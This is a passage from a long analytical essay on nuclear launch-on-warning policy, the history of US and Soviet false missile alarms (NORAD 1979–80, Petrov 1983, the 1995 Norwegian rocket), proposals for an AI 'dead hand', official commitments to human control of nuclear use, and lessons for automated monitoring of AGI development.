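Military planners kept returning to launch on warning. In 1968 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from leaving their silos. Its planners concluded that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer". They also called it "politically unacceptable", but hoped that better sensors and faster decision procedures would weaken the objections.

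Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, made the best case for launch on warning. He argued that it would help deter a Soviet attack on the American silos, because the missiles might be gone before the Soviet warheads arrived. He wrote in 1970 that this made an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He insisted on "unambiguous" warning, admitted that the tactic was not certain to work, and wanted the capability without necessarily adopting it as a doctrine. As President Carter's defense secretary, he supported putting a version of the tactic into the war plan.

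Paul Nitze, who like Brown was negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union in 1970, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis. He saw two other ways to deal with vulnerable silos, building a first-strike force or moving the missiles to sea, but admitted that Washington might "be forced" into launch on warning. False alarms were one reason for the danger. A 1969 White House briefing paper reported that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and estimated that the new satellites might produce one false alarm a year.

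The Pentagon's own analysts made a different objection in 1978. They thought the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They also noted that prompt launch would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a well-briefed survivor if communications with the president failed. Prompt launch was supposed to keep a Soviet attack from taking away the president's choice, but it left him almost no time to decide and required someone else to be ready to decide in his place.

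A Minuteman-only option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979. William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, tried to get it removed that autumn. He argued that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also objected that the option aimed largely at Soviet silos that would already be empty, and that its explosions could destroy the warheads of any larger American strike that followed a few minutes later. His memo probably never got past his boss. Within weeks, a false alarm at the North American warning headquarters supported his doubts, although the satellites he distrusted helped show that the alarm was false.

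By then, crews had already been practicing launch on warning ahead of official policy. Blair remembered rehearsing it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, though in 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had said he hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. American negotiators had quoted Laird's statement to the Soviets.

Officials also worried about how much to tell Moscow. The RAND team of 1975 wanted the capability to launch on warning for its deterrent value, but advised against announcing it because the public would think it dangerous. The Air Force planned to demonstrate the capability by firing a test missile in response to a satellite's warning, but the deputy defense secretary cancelled the test. At a National Security Council meeting that December, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational".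 Reagan made this ambiguity official in a 1981 directive. American policy was not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but Soviet planners should remain strongly uncertain about how the United States would respond.

Secrecy did less harm to the American launch-on-warning policy than to Perimeter. Soviet planners could see American satellites go up and knew how fast a Minuteman could launch, so they had reason to worry about prompt launch whatever Washington said.

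### When prompt launch changes the outcome

In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, MIT nuclear security researchers Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp argue against Brown. If the warning is true, they reason, the United States will retaliate whether or not it fires early, and firing early will not stop any incoming warheads. If the warning is false, firing early starts a nuclear war that the country would have avoided by waiting to learn that no attack had happened. The option to fire early therefore makes an American launch more likely only when the warning is false.

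This works only if enough missiles survive an attack, and planners in the 1970s doubted that they would. They expected the Soviet Union to put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles and destroy most of the Minuteman force. In that case, firing early would also make a great difference when the warning was true. Montoya and Kemp tested how many missiles would survive an attack with current weapons. They simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silos, 10,000 times for each of four attack plans, and assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly. About 205 American missiles survived when Russia used one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived when it fired every ballistic missile it had deployed.

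They add that an early launch would waste most of the force, as Odom also complained. By their count, targeting Russia's missile, bomber and submarine bases would take about 300 of the 400 missiles, leaving 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, most of the 300 would have nothing left to hit, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover the targets that the plan assigned to the other 100.

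The comparison is weaker for a smaller attack. If Russia fired one warhead at each silo and kept the rest of its missiles, some Russian silos would still be loaded, and 205 missiles could not cover every target on the original list. But the United States would still have about 1,000 warheads on submarines, so the smaller attack does not justify prompt launch either.

A more serious gap is that the simulation counts missiles but leaves out the means of ordering them to fire. Kalashnikov's estimate that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after an American strike rested mainly on broken communications, and the 1981 Pentagon study found the American links fragile as well. A defender of prompt launch can fairly say that a surviving missile is useless if no order reaches it. For this reason, the United States has aircraft that can take over launch control, though Cortino and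 Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, note that experts often question whether the communications network would survive an attack. The gap is a good reason to spend money on communications, but it justifies firing within minutes only while they remain unreliable.

Montoya and Kemp also assume that a president would retaliate after riding out a real attack. An enemy might hope that a president with an hour to think would hold back, and prompt launch makes it riskier to act on that hope. Brown's argument has some force here, but making a very unlikely attack slightly less tempting has to justify running the risk of a mistaken launch every day.

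### The Soviet decision to wait

Soviet planners had even less time than American ones and drew the opposite conclusion. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile design bureaus fought over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war", and the government appointed a commission to settle it. According to Podvig, the commission rejected launch on warning in favor of riding out an attack and then retaliating. The Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so its warning would come too late for a considered decision, and the satellites it planned would confirm an attack without adding much time. Planners were also fairly confident that many silos would survive, because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy them all.

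The commission's choice led to harder silos and to a command system that could still transmit an order during an attack. The choice also depended on modest aims, because a government satisfied with limited retaliation has little reason to launch quickly. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15% of mobile launchers were assumed to survive, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved to launch under attack, which in Soviet usage still meant waiting for the first explosions.

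Americans had trouble believing this, and Soviet officials added to their doubts. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who headed Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait if it received warning of an attack, and that both would empty their silos. The commission's recommendation contradicted this, so Arbatov was either uninformed or bluffing. Under Carter, American intelligence reported that up to 70% of Soviet long-range missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and Odom's office took this as a sign that launch on warning was now feasible. Podvig gives a similar figure, two and a half to three minutes, but as the time a missile needed to launch after surviving a nearby nuclear strike.

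Blair disagreed with Podvig, arguing that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as the sensors improved. Documents on the Soviet side are too scarce to settle this, but Perimeter fits Podvig's account better because it required confirmed explosions.

### Postures today

Russia now mentions launch on warning openly. In its 2020 doctrine the government reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version extends this to a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", a much vaguer trigger than a ballistic missile launch. Podvig accepts that these statements allow launch on warning, but thinks Moscow may have published them mainly to make an attacker less certain. He thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed.

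China has long kept a small nuclear force and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move toward "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese planners' term for firing after detecting an attack but before the warheads arrive. China has been building the satellites and radars for this, as well as more than 300 new silos. Chinese officials can reconcile this policy with their promise because the enemy would have launched first, but after a false alarm China would unknowingly use nuclear weapons first.

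In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration wrote that the United States "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response", while keeping the ability to launch that way. Presidents George W. Bush and Obama had criticised the posture but left it in place. Montoya and Kemp estimate that a president would have at most 20 minutes to decide if the incoming missiles were land-based, and possibly no time if they came from a submarine near the coast.

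Congress has meanwhile made it harder to get rid of the land-based missiles that create the pressure to launch quickly. Every year since fiscal year 2017, it had forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 of them. The defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 made permanent both this minimum and a minimum of 450 launch facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. Nitze's idea of moving the missiles to sea would now require a new law.

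### The proposal for an American dead hand

In their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in American nuclear strategy, argued that Russia's hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could reduce the time between detection and impact until no president could respond. They therefore proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces, using responses that leaders had chosen in advance. They borrowed Perimeter's nickname, but they wanted a faster response, whereas the best argument for Perimeter was that it let leaders take more time to decide.

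That autumn, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he wanted AI used throughout the military but was hesitant to use it in nuclear command and control.

Another problem with the proposal, as Montoya and Kemp point out, is that current American sensors cannot reliably detect the cruise missiles and hypersonic vehicles that Lowther and McGiffin feared. A computer that depended on those sensors would decide sooner than a president but with no more information about the attack. If the sensors miss a weapon completely, a fast computer does not help, whereas submarines that survive the attack can still retaliate days later. Lowther and McGiffin's argument about the president's position is stronger. A person with two minutes to judge sensor readings can exercise little judgment, and a rule that keeps this person in the procedure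 may not make it much safer.

### Official promises that a human will decide

Official policy, however, is that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy write that the American command system follows an "always/never" rule, under which it must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and must never allow a launch without one. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Cortino and Murphy note.

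No treaty binds any nuclear state to these promises. The agreement with China is narrower than the American promise of 2022 because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information a leader would base that decision on. Under that agreement, AI could still produce the warning, judge its reliability and rank the president's options.

American law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in the AGORA database as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Encode, an advocacy group that helped to write the provision, welcomed it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and said that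 it kept final authorisation under human control. That description is generous. The section has no penalty or reporting duty, and its words about human action cover how a president's decision is carried out, not how the president reaches it. In the same section, Congress recommends using AI to strengthen early-warning networks.

Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would bar AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The House passed its own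 defence bill 216 to 212 in July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act.

The rules for other autonomous weapons are looser. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can satisfy by studying the situation and choosing to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold,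 2026) discusses these measures alongside a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly with AI was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. Strategic Air Command planners reasoned similarly about missiles in 1968.

### Short windows and acts nobody can recall

The promises of human control do not specify how long the human should have to decide, a question that troubled the Pentagon's analysts in 1978. Bombers can be recalled after launch, but missiles cannot. A short warning is therefore manageable with bombers, because they can take off at once and the president can use the hours of flight to find out what happened. When there is plenty of time, people can check the evidence before they do something irreversible. Automation becomes attractive when the act is irreversible and a person must decide within minutes or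 lose the chance, but a machine's mistake in that situation is also permanent.

Most enforcement against AGI projects would allow more time for a decision than launch on warning does. A large training run takes weeks or months, which is long enough for inspectors to visit and for governments to debate what to do. If an enforcing AI locked a set of chips, officials could unlock them the next day, just as a president can recall bombers after sending them up. Bombing a data centre is irreversible, but governments would have weeks to decide, so they would not need to let a machine order it.

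The hard cases are a project discovered within hours of success and a dangerous, already trained model that someone could copy at any moment. Governments could prepare for them by adopting measures that give them more time to decide, as the Soviet commission did when it chose hardened silos over quicker decisions. The multi-country hardware locks that Scher and colleagues mention would provide some of that time. Inspectors who were unsure could withhold the next approval, and the chips would stop while they investigated.

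## Incident records: false alarms in US and Soviet warning systems

Launch on warning depends on accurate warnings. The best records of how often warnings were false come from 1979 and 1980, when computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters, sent out several false reports of Soviet attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) describes Senators Hart and Goldwater's investigation of the latest of these alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), covers both the alarms and the computers' troubled history. The National Security Archive has since published memos in which officials explained the alarms to the White House, sometimes on the same day.

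### How officers sorted the alarms

Four American command posts judged warnings: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. Other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and sent its results to the other three posts. Officers at those posts could therefore compare NORAD's assessment with some of the evidence behind it.

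When something looked like a possible launch, the officers held a conference call. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine calls and 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, and none in any earlier year |

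In 1979 there were 1,544 routine calls and 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. Hart and Goldwater did not explain why the rate of routine calls had more than doubled.

Few of the routine calls resulted from mistakes. Things on the ground and in the atmosphere can give off heat like a rocket engine's, and the satellites have to detect every real launch without swamping officers with reports of these other heat sources. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". Officers also held a call when someone moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Real launches added to the total, and Defense Secretary Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told President Carter that the Soviet Union made about 50 to 60 test launches a year, mostly in directions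 that threatened nobody.

These counts do not include equipment faults. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of such incidents before June 1980.

Popular accounts often quote a much larger number, 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack between 1977 and 1984. The Senate report cannot be the source, because it stops in June 1980. But Hart and Goldwater's 3,703 routine calls in 18 months come to about 2,470 a year, close to the yearly average of about 2,600 for the larger number. The larger number is therefore almost certainly a total of routine missile display conferences. If so, it includes real Soviet test launches and sensor adjustments, and "false indications" is misleading. Threat assessment conferences, the more serious kind of alarm, happened four times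 in the 18 months that the senators covered.

### Real objects that the sensors misread

Real objects in the sky triggered two of those four conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, built to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up a piece of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. The system reported a launch and predicted an impact. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom at four in the morning to say that a missile was coming from off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told his boss that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

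In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Early in a flight, warning computers can only estimate a range of places where a missile might land, and for one missile that range included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the resulting conference call ended after five minutes, once the officers knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Odom thought the officers might have avoided calling the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

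Errors like these go back to the start of the warning network. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The 1983 alarm that Petrov doubted was a similar error, in which software misread satellite data collected in difficult light. GAO expected such errors to continue because no designer can anticipate every exception.

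### Test data taken for an attack

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 came from a simulated Soviet attack that was part of the testing of NORAD's new computers. The simulation appeared on the live displays, and the system automatically sent it to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

Brown explained the episode to Carter in a top secret memo, which Odom (1979) forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was a simulation, so they followed the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. Brown wrote that a threat assessment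 conference settled the matter in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD gave the all-clear after eight minutes.

NORAD launched ten fighters, and the emergency command plane that the president would use in a nuclear war took off without him. Kimball (2019) wrote in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bombers and missiles also went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had reason to play the incident down, but his version is more likely because he was writing secretly to a president who could easily have found out about a full alert.

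The cause was never clearly established, although the press reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Investigators working for Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, studied the failure for four months but could not reproduce it. Hartinger (1980) admitted this in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure.

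Brown nevertheless told Carter that the possibility of a repeat "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Test data got into the live system twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a radar that was not yet in service was running simulations, and its computer matched a simulated missile to a real target. The next day, NORAD was testing the link to a warning satellite. Participants had 72 hours' notice, a general was supervising, and special lights showed that a test was under way. An operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, perhaps on a wrong instruction from the United States, and the test data went out as real.

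Both errors led to a missile display conference, and neither set off any military reaction. The notice that Brown had relied on did not keep the test data out, but it let everyone recognize the data at once on 6 March. NORAD later moved its software testing to separate computers at a cost of $16 million, and GAO expected the move to end this type of alarm.

Soviet crews made the same kind of mistake. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling the division or the army above it. The training data contained a missile attack from China. According to Podvig, the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles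 would have landed. In March 1979 a crew was using the path of an American missile for calibration, and a Soviet computer processed it as a real flight.

Neither event triggered the launch procedure, so nobody had to consider sending the preliminary command. But there is much less evidence about Soviet alarms than American ones, and nobody has published Soviet counts comparable to Hart and Goldwater's. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known, but less serious ones may not have been recorded.

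### A faulty chip in the message line

NORAD continually sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled the message began randomly turning some of the zeros into 2s, and different command posts received different numbers.

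A feature meant to make the system more reliable had created a new way for it to fail. NORAD could not see the failure because its own displays, which got their data by another route, never showed the false missiles, and it had no screen that showed what it was sending to others.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD's engineers began to investigate.

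The fault recurred on 3 June and lasted half an hour. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the night's events from three main accounts: the Senate report; the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter four days later; and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. The accounts give slightly different times, but the order of events is fairly clear.

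| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sounds its alarm, and bomber and tanker crews board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports all clear, because no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The display at SAC has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
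| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
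| 2:54 | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater reported that SAC also telephoned NORAD near the beginning and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. If that is right, NORAD had rejected the alarm three times before the duty officer escalated it. Brown wrote that the officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the boards that showed the missiles also showed that no sensor had detected any.

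Hart and Goldwater said the escalation was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous" and finds no good reason why the officers could not have stopped earlier. The escalation also led the Pacific Command's plane to take off, although the people on the call believed nothing was coming. The plane's instructions called for takeoff preparations whenever such a conference met.

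Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called back to say there were 2,200, then called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The story probably belongs to 3 June 1980, as Kimball dates it, though the National Security Archive dated it to 9 November 1979. The hour and the rising numbers fit the June alarm. Gates's explanation, that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits the November alarm, so he may have merged the two.

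After 3 June, NORAD added a program to catch the fault. Hoping to reproduce the error, it also returned its computers to that night's configuration while they were still connected to the other command posts. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the new program failed to catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and Maryland's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD formally rejected the alarm within four minutes and the conference closed, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

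Official accounts of that afternoon disagree. GAO lists a threat assessment conference, but Odom reported the same day, in the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that officers had contained the alarm below that level. The memo is the better evidence, and it matches Hart and Goldwater's list of conferences.

The chip is a good but incomplete explanation. Engineers at several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of its failure, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain a display of 6 missiles or of 9,000. In his 7 June memo, Brown wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He told the president that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert. He was right to be cautious, since GAO found in 1985 that false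 events had continued.

### A notice that did not arrive

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than anything launched from the site before. It climbed towards the North Pole to about 1,500 kilometres, where the Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk could detect it. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

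The news agency Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, but withdrew the story about an hour later. The report could not have been true, because Russia had no missile defences in the region. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase" during the incident to talk to his commanders. Podvig thinks this is untrue. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the suitcases that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later.

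Geoffrey Forden of MIT takes a darker view, writing in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that since the late 1970s American and Russian missile crews had each twice come close to launching. Podvig's account of 1995 is more convincing because he follows the procedure step by step. Even if the leaders did hold a conference, they could at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage, and no account of the incident suggests that they sent it.

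The radar worked correctly and detected a real rocket. The alarm probably resulted from an administrative mistake. Norway had announced the launch and the areas where debris might fall, but the announcement apparently never reached the radar's operators. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

### What stopped the alarms

In each incident, someone had a second source of evidence. American designers had paired satellites with radars, and in November 1979 and June 1980 both were working and neither had detected anything. That was enough to discredit the computers' warnings, since it was not credible that every sensor would miss a mass attack.

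Hart and Goldwater list two more reasons why the officers disbelieved the June displays. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts saw different numbers. This was partly luck, because the faulty chip put out random 2s, and a fault that sent the same plausible picture to every post would have been harder to dismiss. The November simulation was plausible because people had written it to resemble a Soviet attack, and NORAD's staff believed it for about a minute.

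Separating the officers who judged a warning from those who would act on it also helped. SAC ran the bombers, and NORAD told it whether the country was under attack. Hart and Goldwater considered combining the two jobs because the Air Force had scattered responsibility for the warning equipment among several commands. They concluded that one commander should manage the equipment, but that judging whether an attack was under way should stay separate from responding to it.

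The early responses to an alarm were also reversible. In June 1980 SAC's crews started their engines, then shut them down and went back to their barracks. Brown explained to Carter that crews reacted this way because of an earlier safety improvement. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Better warning later allowed it to keep them on the ground, but then the crews had to react to every warning, even ones that were probably false, in case they had only minutes to escape.

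Even reversible steps carry risk if an enemy can see them. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply, drafted largely at the Pentagon, called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". When reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and then another American one, an unnamed defense official would not rule it out. He said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

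Soviet officers' distrust of their equipment was a further safeguard. By Podvig's account, operators knew the warning system was unreliable, so alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly without anyone acting on them. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres an order putting the Strategic Rocket Forces on combat alert. One division obeyed, while the others recognised the order as an error and ignored it. Such distrust prevents accidents, but it would also have slowed the response to a real attack. Brown saw the same danger on the American side and promised Carter that repeated false alarms would not cause officers to ignore a real warning.

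### When the checklist prevails

Hart and Goldwater found the June alarms reassuring overall. They wrote that the electronics had produced false information, but that people had judged it correctly and prevented anything irrevocable. Brown had drawn much the same conclusion about the November alarm.

Podvig (2023) draws a less comfortable conclusion from the same night. "Having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything," he writes, because operators have checklists to go through. They could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack under way, but they still gave a great deal of weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig thinks the missile display conferences of 3 and 6 June should never have met. He finds SAC's alarm on 6 June hardest to excuse, because everybody knew by then that the system was producing false messages. He suggests that a checklist might have included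 an option for not trusting the machine, but this one did not, and the operators evidently did not feel free to add it.

Both readings fit the record, because one concerns what the officers believed and the other what they did. Their beliefs were right almost from the first minute, as the senators say, but their actions followed a procedure based on what the display showed. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, so that step was close to automatic even though a person took it. If the same rule had applied to an irreversible step, he could have prevented it only by disobeying, like Perimeter's crew.

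NORAD and SAC responded by changing the procedure so that SAC's duty officer normally had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. NORAD also changed the format of its line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a screen that showed what NORAD was transmitting.

Hart and Goldwater doubted that any checklist could cover every situation. They asked, but did not answer, what would have happened if a real attack had followed the stray data on 3 June, because there had been "an air of confusion" even after the officers knew the data were wrong. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the alarms, worried that the same false alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have led more nervous officers to do more. Relations between the two countries were bad during the alarms of 1979 and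 1980, but there was no confrontation, so the record cannot show how the safeguards would have performed in one.

### Where the errors came from

In 1979 and 1980, sensors caused the smaller American alarms. Mount Hebo reported one missile, and the Kuril alarm involved four real launches. The displays of hundreds or thousands of missiles came from test software in November 1979 and a communications device in May and June 1980. The satellites and radars were accurate during these mass alarms, so better sensors would not have prevented them. Better sensors also would not have prevented the Soviet demonstration of 1978 or the missing Norwegian notice.

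A system that watched for forbidden AGI development would have similar parts, including detectors such as chip counts or power readings. The warning records suggest that its designers should worry as much about everything around the detectors as about the detectors themselves, which would probably get most of their attention. Engineers would have to test the system with simulated violations, which could be mistaken for real ones because they are written to look convincing. Governments would approve some large training runs, and if an approval never reached the monitor, a legal run would look like a breach, much as the Norwegian rocket looked like a missile. The agency that detected a breach might send its findings to another that could act on them, and the message could change on the way without the sender knowing.

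An autonomous enforcement system would also need to log small faults from its first day. NORAD estimated that its computers had been sending out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded the incidents until June 1980, so there were no records to check for a pattern.

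## Case histories: Petrov and others who doubted an alarm or an order

The records of the American alarms contain times, displays and phone calls, but little about how individual officers reasoned. Almost no documents about the Soviet alarm of 1983 are public, so what is known about it comes mostly from officers' recollections. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet warning and missile-defence forces, described it in a Russian military journal in 1993. Journalists then interviewed the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, many times before he died in 2017. People who want to keep a human in the loop cite his case more than any other, usually assuming that he prevented a nuclear war.

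### The night of 26 September 1983

Soviet radars could give leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning of American missiles. The Soviet Union built satellites to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite system, called Oko ("eye"), entered service in December 1982, before it was fully ready. By September 1983 it had seven working satellites, which took turns watching the American missile fields.

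Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and a software engineer. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, where he spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs. He also worked 12-hour shifts at its control centre, Serpukhov-15, and was covering for a sick colleague that night. According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers were in the room below his desk.

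Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a panel lit up with the word "launch". Podvig reconstructs what followed:

1. A computer algorithm classified a satellite's signal as one missile launch and, a few minutes later, as several. The warning changed to "missile attack".
2. The alarm went automatically to the command post of the early-warning army. It apparently travelled on by itself as far as the General Staff.
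3. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault.
4. Operators looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which they could view separately from the computer's verdict. It did not confirm a launch.
5. Petrov told the army's command centre that he judged the alarm to be false.

The count had reached five missiles. The computer had already reported them, and Petrov described picking up the phone to say that the alarm was false. Forden and his co-authors think the General Staff may have been phoning him for more information. In many retellings he instead kept quiet about the launches. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, for example, has him deciding not to report them to his superiors, in breach of his instructions. But his job was to assess the warning, and he did so, taking a risk because his assessment contradicted the computer's. Had he confirmed the attack, he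 told the BBC, "nobody would have said a word against it".

### Why he called it false

Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alarm. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he could not see why anyone would start a nuclear war with five. The five also seemed to come from a single base. Although relations were bad, he thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely. The warning system was new and known to give false alarms, and he had been debugging its main computer for weeks. Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that the console gave the warning its highest reliability grade. This made Petrov more suspicious, because he did not believe the system could reach that level of certainty under the conditions.

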